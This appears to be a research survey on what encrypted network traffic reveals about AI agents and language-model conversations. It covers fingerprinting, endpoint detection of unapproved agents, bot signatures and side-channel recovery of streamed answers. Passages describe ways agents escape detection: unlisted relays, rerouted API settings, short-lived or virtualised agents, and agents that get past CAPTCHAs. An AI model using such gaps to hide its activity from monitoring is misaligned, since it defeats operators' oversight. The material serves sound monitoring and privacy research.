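# How much of an AI agent's reasoning and actions is visible from its network traffic

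## What an AI agent sends over the network and who can see it

An AI agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions for tools to carry out, such as searching the web, downloading files or running commands on a computer. Most agents use a model that runs in a company's data centre, so almost every step of their work sends data over the internet. Encryption hides the contents of these messages but leaves their size, their timing and usually their destination visible. Researchers have started to measure how much an outsider can infer from this information about which agent is running, what it is doing and why. Companies are interested because their staff run unapproved agents, and privacy researchers are interested because an internet provider or a government can watch the same traffic.

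*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts a program as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools of its own, such as a command line or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition.

### One question, followed step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent's software sends the model's provider a single request containing its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's question. The provider streams the answer back, sending tokens (words or parts of words) as the model produces them. One request and its answer make up a model call. The answer contains either a message for the user, which ends the work, or a tool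 call, which is an action for the agent's software to carry out. After a tool call, the software performs the action, appends the result to the request and sends everything again.

Suppose someone asks an agent when a particular bridge opened, and the agent needs one web search and one web page to find out.

1. The agent's software looks up the numerical address of the provider's server through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and opens a connection. The question leaves the machine in the first model call, together with the instructions and the list of tools. The answer that comes back contains a request for a web search.
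2. Where the search goes depends on the agent. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded a question-answering run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Claude Code hands the search to the model's provider, so the traffic goes to the provider's servers and no search engine appears in it. An agent with its own search tool would contact the search service directly.
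3. The next model call carries the search results, and its answer names a page to read. The software looks up the website's name and downloads the page. Until now only the provider and the operator of the DNS server had received anything from the machine.
4. The text of the page goes out to the provider in a last model call, and the final answer streams back to the user's screen. If the agent itself runs in the cloud, the answer makes a further trip, from the agent's server to the user's browser.

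The text of a web page that an agent reads crosses the network twice, first from the website to the agent's machine and then from the machine to the model provider. A command that only reads a local file sends nothing when it runs, but its output goes to the provider with the next model call. In Codex, every request also repeats the conversation so far, so uploads grow with each step until the software replaces the history with a shorter version.

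Real runs generate more traffic than the bridge example. Bolin says an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back. Li and colleagues collected 1,014 question-answering runs, which produced 88,814 two-way network flows, or about 88 per run. They divide a run into behaviour primitives, which are steps with a single subgoal each, such as searching the web or writing code. In the run they plotted, traffic came in bursts near the start of each step.

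### What encryption hides and what it leaves

Nearly all the content in these steps travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard. The two ends begin with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity and both sides agree on secret keys. They then split the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypt each one separately. Someone who intercepts the records cannot read them, and cannot change them without the receiver noticing. But every record begins with an unencrypted header that gives its length, so "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits" (Rescorla, 2026).

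McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study of streamed answers from 28 models, write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original data, the ciphertext is its encrypted form and C is a small constant. In TLS 1.3 the constant consists of one byte for the record's type plus the overhead of the cipher, which is 16 bytes for the widely used AES-GCM. A 400-byte piece of an answer therefore becomes 417 encrypted bytes, and anyone who subtracts 17 has the original length back. The sender may add padding, meaning filler bytes that blur the length, but Rescorla leaves each application to decide whether and how much. The relation matters for agents because streaming sends one answer as many small pieces, each with a length of its own.

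Destinations stay visible because routers need an address to deliver each packet. The server's name is often sent unencrypted too, in the DNS lookup and again in the first message of the handshake, though an extension specified by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* can hide it in the handshake. Canale and Soulis point out that many model services sit behind content-delivery networks, whose servers also pass on traffic for unrelated sites, so an observer may learn less from an address than expected. Packet sizes, times, directions and (usually) destinations make up the metadata.

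Researchers need a fixed form for this material before they can do anything with it. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write the traffic trace of one session as a list of *n* packets:

F = {(t₁, s₁, d₁), (t₂, s₂, d₂), …, (tₙ, sₙ, dₙ)}

Here t is the time since the first packet, s the packet's size and d its direction. The trace of the bridge question might begin (0.00 s, 1,400 bytes, out), (0.01 s, 900 bytes, out), (0.85 s, 190 bytes, in), (0.88 s, 187 bytes, in). The first two packets would carry the request, and the last two would carry the start of a streamed answer, after a pause while the model computes. Pouryousef and colleagues leave addresses out of the trace and Li and colleagues mask them, so their results measure how much the size and timing of the traffic reveal without the destination address.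 An internet provider can usually see the addresses too.

The method for reading such traces comes from website fingerprinting, which is older than today's language models. Researchers record many visits to a set of web pages, train a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into classes) on the labelled traces, and test whether it can tell which page a new trace came from. A traffic fingerprint is a pattern regular enough for a trained classifier to recognise. Website fingerprinting worked even over Tor, a network designed to conceal which sites a person visits. Researchers studying agents use the same procedure and often the same programs. Eight of the 13 methods that Li and colleagues tested came from website fingerprinting.

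Pouryousef and colleagues repeat a warning from the older field that laboratory performance may not carry over to real traffic, where network conditions change. Their own tests assume the observer knows where each session begins and ends, which is hard to determine on a busy line.

### Who can see which part

The on-path observer, who watches encrypted traffic pass without decrypting or changing it, has the least information. McDonald and Bar Or describe this observer as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. In the bridge example, an on-path observer close to the user sees the entire trace, from the first upload to the streamed answer, but can't read any of the words.

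The operator of the website that supplied the page receives a much smaller part of the task but can read all of that part. The operator sees exactly which page the agent requested, but not the model calls before and after. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) describes the same position for operators of remote tools, who see the names, arguments, results and order of the calls they serve, but not the user's conversation or the agent's reasoning. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) notes that a website operator needs only a site that the agent contacts, not a privileged place on the network like that of an internet provider or a DNS operator.

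Whoever owns the machine can collect endpoint evidence, such as the running processes, the commands they start and the configuration files they use. Someone who owns only the network can see much less. According to Canale and Soulis, a company's network team misses which program opened a connection, what laptops do away from the office, and any model that runs on the laptop itself, because calls to that model never leave the laptop. Unless the company decrypts its own machines' traffic, its network team sees what any other on-path observer would see, though it has a better idea of whose laptops the traffic comes from.

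The model provider receives every model call in full. Each Codex request repeats what came before, so one late request can hold nearly the whole task, including the question, the search results and the text of the page. The provider can also read reasoning that the machine's owner cannot. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block, and Bolin explains that OpenAI's servers can decrypt the block when the agent sends it back. For customers who have opted for "zero data retention", OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so there may be little left to read a month later.

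Developers with access to the model's internals can also study its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. These developers usually work for the provider, but anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has the same access.

### How to read a detection score

Most results in this field are scores for classifiers, and some of these scores make the classifiers look better than they are. For example, a hypothetical company records 10,010 agent sessions, and in 10 of them the agent is copying customer files to an outside server. The base rate, meaning how often the targeted behaviour occurs in the monitored traffic, is therefore about 0.1 per cent. A classifier flags 8 of the 10 real cases and 100 harmless sessions, 108 in total.

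- Recall, the share of real cases that the classifier flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 8 out of 108, or about 7 per cent.
- Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the classifier labels correctly, is 9,908 out of 10,010, or 99 per cent.

A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, which is 89.5 per cent here (80 for the real cases, 99 for the harmless ones). Balanced accuracy is fairer, but it doesn't show how many false alarms someone has to look into, in this case 100. Precision does reflect them, and it depends heavily on the base rate. With 1,000 real cases and 1,000 harmless ones, the same classifier would flag 800 of the real cases and 10 of the harmless ones, for a precision of nearly 99 per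 cent. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision of their classifiers for traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one they were looking for.

A score can also mislead if it comes from a closed-world test, in which every trace belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on ten agents, with no "none of these" option, will assign an eleventh agent to one of the ten. A closed-world test can't detect this error because it includes no traces from an eleventh agent.

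### Four questions with unequal answers

An outsider might want to know which agent or model is running, what topic or task it is working on, which tool calls it makes, and why it makes them. It helps to treat these as separate questions because people sometimes take a good score on one as evidence about another.

Researchers have so far had the most success inferring which model is in use. Pouryousef and colleagues told ten models apart with a balanced accuracy of 97.7 per cent, where guessing would give 10. The test was closed-world and used fairly small open-weight models running on the researchers' own server, so the figure may not hold for a commercial service under load. The same team was less accurate at inferring topics. Their classifier sorted prompts it had not seen before into six categories with 67.4 per cent accuracy, using only the response traffic, where guessing would give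 16.7. They did better at identifying whole tasks carried out by teams of agents, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of task, perhaps because a long task produces more traffic to learn from.

Classifiers score lower on single steps. Li and colleagues sorted their agents' steps into 47 groups, such as searching or writing code, and tested eight classifiers on them. The best put 46.2 per cent of the steps in the right group and the worst 35.5 per cent. That is far above chance for 47 groups, but an investigator who used the best classifier to reconstruct a session would still get more than half of the steps wrong.

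Network traffic may not reveal an agent's purpose, since the same tool calls can serve opposite ends. An engineer and a saboteur could both have an agent look up the same bridge, and the two traces might be indistinguishable. The closest test so far is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who tried to separate 20 malicious runs from 189 benign ones. All 13 methods had an accuracy above 90 per cent, but calling every run benign would have given 90.4 per cent. One method, AWF, got exactly that figure while finding 3 of the 20 malicious runs. Another, Deep Fingerprinting, found 17 with only two false alarms, so the traffic clearly differed between the two groups. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks counted as malicious, and the classifier learned to recognise those tasks. One task was breaking into a deliberately vulnerable web application, and a security tester hired to do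 the same thing would leave much the same trace.

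## Recognising that an agent is running, and which one

The easiest way to notice an agent is by where its traffic goes. If a laptop keeps contacting Anthropic's API, something on it is probably using a Claude model. Anthropic publishes a range of IP addresses reserved for its API, so the address alone is enough to identify this traffic.

Most destinations are less helpful. Canale and Soulis catalogued 184 host names and address ranges for AI services, and they list only 50 of these under "model providers", such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The rest are mostly intermediaries, hosting platforms, chat websites and developer tools.

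### Where the destination misleads

OpenAI and Mistral put their APIs behind shared content-delivery networks, so an IP address alone doesn't identify them. The name in the DNS lookup would, but an agent looks the name up when it opens a connection and may then use that connection for an hour without another lookup.

Aggregators such as OpenRouter resell hundreds of models from many providers through one API. The traffic goes to the aggregator whichever model answers, so the destination shows that a model is in use but not which one.

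Gateways and relays also stand between agent and provider. A gateway can be a hosted service, such as Cloudflare AI Gateway, or a program that a company runs on its own server, such as LiteLLM. A relay offers a provider's API under a domain name chosen by the relay's operator. An observer who checks destinations against a list will miss any relay that isn't on it. Commercial products such as Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps have the same weakness. It recognises more than 31,000 applications but, according to Microsoft, can't discover one that is missing from its catalogue.

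An agent's model calls are easy to reroute. Most agents read the address of the model service from a setting, such as the environment variable OPENAI_BASE_URL, and editing that setting redirects the calls. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as using their employer's gateway. Someone watching the network then sees only an unfamiliar server, though someone with access to the machine can read the setting to learn where the calls go.

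Even a correctly identified destination shows only that some program is communicating with a model. An agent that can run shell commands may call the same API as a chat program that can't take actions, or as software the company approved long ago.

### Programs that behave like agents

An observer could ignore names and look for what agents do, which is keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that this behaviour isn't distinctive enough to identify an agent. The command npm install, which developers use to add JavaScript packages, also runs commands while downloading over an encrypted connection. So do code editors with a built-in terminal and many system administrators' scripts.

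They put the argument formally. Everything observable about a running program *p* is a pair

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β(p) is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections, and ι(p) is its identity, meaning any text or address that names the software or the remote service. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if

β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

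If two programs *a* and *b* behave identically, a detector *f* that looks only at behaviour must return f(a) = f(b). If only *a* is an agent, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*. Such pairs are easy to construct. For example, a script that contacts a model's API at regular intervals and runs a command each time becomes an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour if the API is replaced with a package index.

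Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial, and logically it is, but how much it matters depends on how closely ordinary programs resemble real agents. Their definition of behaviour includes the timing and volume of traffic, and there is no reason for a package index to stream its answers as a model does. Researchers have identified models from streamed answers, and the AgentPrint classifier tells agents apart by their network traffic patterns. Canale and Soulis concede that a detector built on features like these might separate real agents from real automation. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out traffic analysis, but it does undermine cruder rules that check only what processes are running and whether they have a connection open.

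### A test with twelve synthetic agents

Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on 24 small programs. Twelve were synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection open to a real model service, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key and ran a harmless command each time. Three were AI components that don't count as agents, such as a script that called a model but had no tools.

The other nine were harmless. Three were exact twins, which ran the agents' own scripts against the Python package index, npm's registry and a Microsoft service. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as copying a code repository with git. The last was a loop of git commands that had inherited the OPENAI_BASE_URL setting. The researchers ran the whole bench five times as an ordinary user and five times as an administrator.

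The narrow rule flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) that had an encrypted web connection open and had started a shell. The broad rule applied the same test to every program. Canale and Soulis compared both rules with their own program, Agent Detector, which also looks for a shell, but only one started by a process it has already linked to a model through an address, a name or a setting. They also tested a detector that checked only the names of program files. The table gives the results for an ordinary user, with a program counted as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

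| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names only | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. Among the programs already running on the first author's laptop, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code, which is an agent, but also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer.

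Agent Detector's perfect score deserves little weight. With so few programs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for its precision and recall both run from 74 to 100 per cent and overlap with those of the behavioural rules. Canale and Soulis had also corrected Agent Detector after it failed on five of these 21 cases, and they ran everything on a single laptop.

The behavioural rules' scores depend just as much on what went into the bench. Without the three twins, the narrow rule's precision would have been 90 per cent (9 out of 10). The agents' keys were also invalid, so the real model services refused their requests and never streamed an answer. Streaming is the signal most likely to separate an agent from its twin, and the bench couldn't test a detector that uses it.

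### What the machine's owner can find, and when

Agent Detector works from endpoint evidence, which Canale and Soulis sort into six layers: the software's identity, its running processes, its connections, installation records, configuration files, and traces of past use. Some agents leave far more evidence than others. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, while a home-made Python agent left only a shell and a connection to a model service.

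The connection can be hard to interpret because Windows lists the remote address of every connection but not the name behind it. Agent Detector takes the name from the DNS cache, where Windows keeps the results of recent lookups. Once an entry expires, an address on a shared content-delivery network could belong to almost anyone. To see how quickly this happens, Canale and Soulis had agents hold connections open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq for six minutes, three times each, and scanned every 15 seconds. All 12 connections lasted to the end, but no scan could match one to a name after 295 seconds. OpenAI's entries last a minute at most, and in one of its three attempts no scan found the name. In normal use the program scans once an hour, so it would usually miss a long-running agent of this kind.

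Agents that connect only now and then pose a similar problem. One synthetic agent called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Of 40 scans at random moments, 15 detected it. This was a favourable case, because Anthropic's reserved addresses are enough to identify a connection. If the API had been behind a shared network, the scanning program would have needed to catch the connection and a shell at the same instant, which happened in only 4 of the 40 scans.

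Three more agents went completely undetected. One used a relay that wasn't in the catalogue, one ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, and one ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on Windows.

Continuous logging of DNS lookups and new processes should catch more of the short-lived agents, though Canale and Soulis did not test this. A network operator who records lookups as they happen doesn't need the cache either, provided the lookups are unencrypted. But the operator can't see the shell, which is the evidence that distinguishes an agent from a chat program.

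When run with administrator rights, Agent Detector listed two Windows services belonging to Claude Desktop and the Codex app as active. These services keep running whether or not anyone is using the apps, so a running process doesn't prove that an agent is doing any work.

### What a website can tell about its visitors

A website operator can query a visitor's browser but can't inspect the visitor's machine. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built websites that query the browser and sent six web agents to them: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. They also sent older automation tools and visited the sites themselves. They collected 1,383 usable visits in four weeks and trained classifiers to identify which tool, if any, was behind each one.

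The classifiers used three kinds of information. The first was the visitor's IP address and the network it belonged to. The second came from the TLS handshake, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. This list differs between programs, and a method called JA4 condenses it into a short code. The third was a set of browser attributes, such as screen size, permissions and the number of processor cores. A script in the page reads most of these.

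| Information used | Visible to an on-path observer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | yes | 59.6% |
| TLS handshake | yes | 45.4% |
| Both of these | yes | 80.6% |
| Browser attributes | no | 93.1% |
| Everything | no | 99.3% |

An on-path observer near the website could therefore reach 80.6 per cent, with most of the errors among agents that run on the user's own machine. Claude for Chrome, for example, is an extension to an ordinary browser, so its handshake looks like one from a person's browser. Cloud agents were easier to tell apart. The classifier recognised ChatGPT Agent from its unique JA4 code alone. The user's internet provider is worse placed to identify cloud agents, because their visits to websites don't pass through the user's home connection.

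Some agents offer a "stealth" mode, but in these tests it often made them more conspicuous. For example, Crawl4AI in stealth mode reported a non-standard value for its notification permission. Although they were recognisable, OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every anti-bot defence that Fayolle and colleagues installed, including two kinds of CAPTCHA.

The 99.3 per cent comes from a narrow closed-world test in which the only human visitors were the researchers, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. A shop with a million customers has a far greater variety of browsers, and the experiment can't be used to estimate how many of those customers the classifier would mistake for agents.

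### Which model is choosing the actions

Recognising the product often doesn't identify the model it is using, because many agents can run on several. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model from what an agent does on a page, assuming that the website already knows its visitor is an agent. They gave 14 models the same tasks, answering questions using Wikipedia and finding products on Amazon. All the models controlled the browser through the same software, called a harness. The researchers inserted a script into each page to record clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, and when each happened. They then computed 41 features per session, such as the average pause between clicks, and trained classifiers on them.

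They report the results as F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best type of classifier had an average F1 over all 14 models, known as macro F1, of between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing would give about 7 per cent. The abstract's figure of up to 96 per cent is the F1 for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The classifier's macro F1 rose from 27 per cent after ten recorded events to 72 per cent after a hundred.

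Timing mattered most, especially how long a model paused and how much the pauses varied, so the classifier may partly have been recognising the servers that ran the models. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by changing the serving software for three models, and macro F1 stayed at 83 to 84 per cent. They did not vary the servers' hardware or location, so these could still have affected the results for models accessed through a commercial API. Random delays between actions made a classifier trained on normal sessions much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions largely restored its performance.

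Changing the harness lowered scores far more. In a test with six models, classifiers trained on one harness and tested on another scored between 10 and 21 per cent, where guessing would give 17. Training on both harnesses brought scores back to between 74 and 81 per cent. The classifier evidently learns how a model behaves in a particular harness and, to a large extent, on a particular website. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, it scored 30 per cent or less.

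The classifier is also weak at detecting new models. The researchers left each model out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. It did better than chance for most models. For Seed-2.0-Lite, it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks, even though that model was the easiest to recognise when it was in the training data.

All of this depends on a script in the page. Scrolling or pausing often sends nothing over the network, and encryption hides which link an agent clicked, so an on-path observer couldn't collect most of the 41 features.

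### Agents that identify themselves

Website operators would have to guess less if agents identified themselves. Many already do, through the User-Agent line that every browser sends or through published lists of IP addresses. But anyone can copy a User-Agent line, and agent operators often rent their addresses from cloud companies that have other customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a cryptographic signature instead.

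1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key and adds the signature, an expiry time and the web address where the public key can be found.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

In late 2026 this was not yet a standard. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote it for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The September 2026 version is a draft that expires in March 2027. The group is running late, since its specifications were due by 30 April 2026, according to the online explainer *web-bot-auth*. Companies have started using signatures anyway. ChatGPT Agent sent signature headers when it visited the websites of Fayolle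 and colleagues, and the explainer says Cloudflare already verifies such signatures for its customers.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the message. Meunier and Major say explicitly that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't identify the model. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again at another. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to make honest agents recognisable from one visit to the next.

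Signatures can also be copied and reused. A signature must cover at least the website's name, but if it covers little else, anyone who obtains it can use it on any page of that site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Agents can restrict reuse by also signing the exact page and request method, but they don't have to.

A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), describes a file in which an operator can state its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. This is the closest thing to a public statement of why an agent is visiting, but the operator writes it, and a signature doesn't prove that its claims are true.

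Signing is voluntary and most web requests are unsigned, so Meunier and Major warn against concluding from a missing signature that a visitor is a person, a machine or someone with something to hide. The signature travels inside the encrypted request, so the website can read it, as can a content-delivery network that decrypts traffic for the site, but an on-path observer can't.

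## What the stream of a model's answers reveals

An observer who knows that a laptop is exchanging data with a language model can also study the encrypted messages that carry the streamed answers. Their sizes and arrival times depend on the text inside. Researchers have used them to infer the topic of a conversation, and a few have tried to recover its wording.

### Length and speed

Encryption adds only a constant number of bytes, so a token's length shows in the size of the message that carries it. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, give the example of a chatbot that replies "I need more details about your rash." Its tokens are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters long, counting the space before each word and treating the full stop as a token. Some services repeated the whole answer so far with every new token. This hid nothing, because the growth from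 one message to the next gives the same numbers:

tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

Here |mᵢ| is the size of message number *i*, less any fixed overhead, and tᵢ is the length of the token it adds.

Many sentences share the same pattern of lengths. Even a sentence with just two blanks, one for a four-letter noun and one for a five-letter noun, has nearly 800,000 possible completions. Weiss and colleagues narrowed the choice by training a language model on chatbot answers, which tend to reuse the same phrases. The model's guess for the reply about the rash was correct except that it had "some details" instead of "more details".

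The speed of the stream also leaks information about the text, because many providers use methods that produce predictable text faster than surprising text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Accepted tokens come out together, but when the large model rejects one, it has to continue from there, which takes longer.

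Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured how the speed of three GPT-4 releases varied with the difficulty of the request. The June 2023 release was equally fast on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program, but the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy requests as on the hard ones. They could also tell medical questions from programming questions on the ChatGPT website, using only the sizes and timing of the packets in a single answer. Their accuracy was 79 per cent for GPT-4 and 82 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

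Timing patterns can go out of date quickly. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. Those for Claude models kept working, those for GPT-4 slowly got worse, and the one for GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An observer would have to keep retraining the classifiers. Canale and Soulis list drawbacks of traffic analysis, including the need for models trained for each agent and provider and results that are only probabilistic.

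### Recovering the words

Weiss and colleagues report that they accurately reconstructed 27 per cent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. These figures probably describe opening sentences rather than whole answers. The corresponding figures in the preprint of *What Was Your Prompt?* are 29 and 55 per cent, and the detailed results show that both cover only the first segment of each answer, which is roughly a sentence. Over whole answers, close reconstructions fell to 5.5 per cent and topic matches to 38 per cent.

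The standard for a topic match was also generous. A guess only had to score above 0.5 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. When the real sentence was a warning that alcohol can harm the liver, the program's guess that alcohol can harm sleep scored 0.66 and counted as a success.

A newer paper, *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports a much stronger attack that recovered about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation, including the user's question. The researchers first recorded thousands of conversations with the same application. For each new trace, their system picked the likely topic and retrieved recorded conversations with similar traffic. Language models then wrote an answer that fitted the observed lengths and a question that could have led to it. The researchers tested the system on questions about ten medical and ten legal topics.

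The 70 per cent is an average of similarity scores, so it doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the facts or words were right. Much of the score comes from the retrieved conversations. The medical questions all followed a template where the user lists symptoms and asks which disease on a given list fits best, so any two of them look alike. The retrieved medical questions alone scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the real ones, and the system's finished guesses scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

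Zhang and colleagues counted a conversation as recovered if the similarity reached 50 per cent, and on average 95 per cent of conversations did. The retrieved examples alone score about 0.69 for medicine and 0.52 for law, averaged across the three similarity measures and over questions and answers. So someone who only found the right topic and copied an old conversation about it would often have reached that threshold.

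Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the actual wording, mainly in the legal answers. For chatbots that sent one token per packet, character-level similarity rose from 0.42 for the retrieved examples to between 0.86 and 0.94. Agents usually reach their models through an API, where the results were weaker. OpenAI's API for GPT-4o sent about two tokens per packet, and character-level similarity on the same legal answers reached only 0.49. Similarity in meaning fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The researchers left the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots out of these tests because they considered those chatbots well protected.

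### Recognising one topic

An observer has an easier task if they only want to know whether someone has raised a particular subject. McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their target and used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version to 28 models 100 times through the services' streaming APIs. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They varied the spacing slightly to make every request unique, so that no service could answer from a stored copy.

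McDonald and Bar Or then trained three types of classifier on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted records. They left 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data, so the classifiers had to recognise the subject in new wordings. They repeated this five times with different divisions of the data and reported the median.

Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A classifier gives each trace a score, and the observer flags traces that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases (higher recall) but usually adds false alarms (lower precision). The curve shows the precision at every level of recall. The area under it is 100 per cent for a perfect classifier, and for random guessing it equals the share of real cases in the test, which is about half here.

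McDonald and Bar Or list scores above 98 per cent for 12 of the 28 models, though they write that 17 passed that mark. The count of 17 fits a threshold of 97 per cent. The difference hardly matters for the conclusion, since most of the services clearly leaked the topic. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Size usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, size alone gave a score that rounds to 100 per cent, while timing alone never scored above 64 per cent. The two were about equally useful for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent around 55 tokens in each message. How a company serves a model also matters. The score for GPT-4o-mini was 98.6 per cent through OpenAI's API and 93.4 per cent through Microsoft's.

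These scores show that a classifier can separate one subject from a random mixture of others, but not how well it would separate that subject from similar ones. Few random Quora questions are about tax fraud or bank secrecy, and answers to those may look much like answers about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions. They expect longer conversations to leak more, which is plausible, but this may not hold for an agent, whose conversation with its model contains code, tool calls and web pages as well as prose.

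All the results predate the changes that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft made to their services between August and October 2025. McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures of this kind, and each reduced the leak without eliminating it.

### One conversation in 10,000

Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far larger share than in real traffic. The table shows part of McDonald and Bar Or's projection for traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering.

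| Model and provider | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | At 10% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Groq) | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
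| GPT-4o-mini (Microsoft) | 93.4% | 100% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 100% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision is 100 per cent if the observer needs to find only a fifth of the targets. If the observer needs to find half of them, precision stays at 100 per cent for eight of the 17 models and falls to between 0.2 and 10.5 per cent for the other nine. The lowest figure, for Llama 4 Scout, means about 500 false alarms for every target found.

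Such sudden drops come from the arithmetic of the projection. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f).

The researchers could only estimate *f* from their test set. They don't give the number of unrelated questions in it, but a fifth of the total would be about 2,340, and the projected figures fit that number well. One false alarm among 2,340 is equivalent to 4.3 among 10,000. At 50 per cent recall, the precision is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3), or about 10.5 per cent. Four of the models have exactly this value, so a single misclassified conversation would explain the whole fall from 100 per cent.

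The same arithmetic makes the perfect scores less convincing. If a test produces no false alarms among 2,340 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce about 13 false alarms, and precision at 20 per cent recall would be only 1.5 per cent. Repeating the test five times helps somewhat, but the repetitions drew on the same pool of questions. Supporting a claim of near-perfect precision at these odds would take a test with hundreds of thousands of unrelated conversations.

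McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the figures extrapolate from the test set and advise caution, but they regard their results as a lower limit on what a real observer could achieve. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. An observer could also wait until the same person had set off several alarms. This would help a lot if false alarms were independent, but someone who often asks about banking law might set them off repeatedly.

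### Model, category and task

Only one of these studies, a benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026, deals with traffic from agents. It covers both single questions to a model and tasks for teams of agents. For the single questions, they sent each of 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 sessions. The prompts fall into six categories: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests.

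The scores in their abstract are higher than the ones in their account of the experiments.

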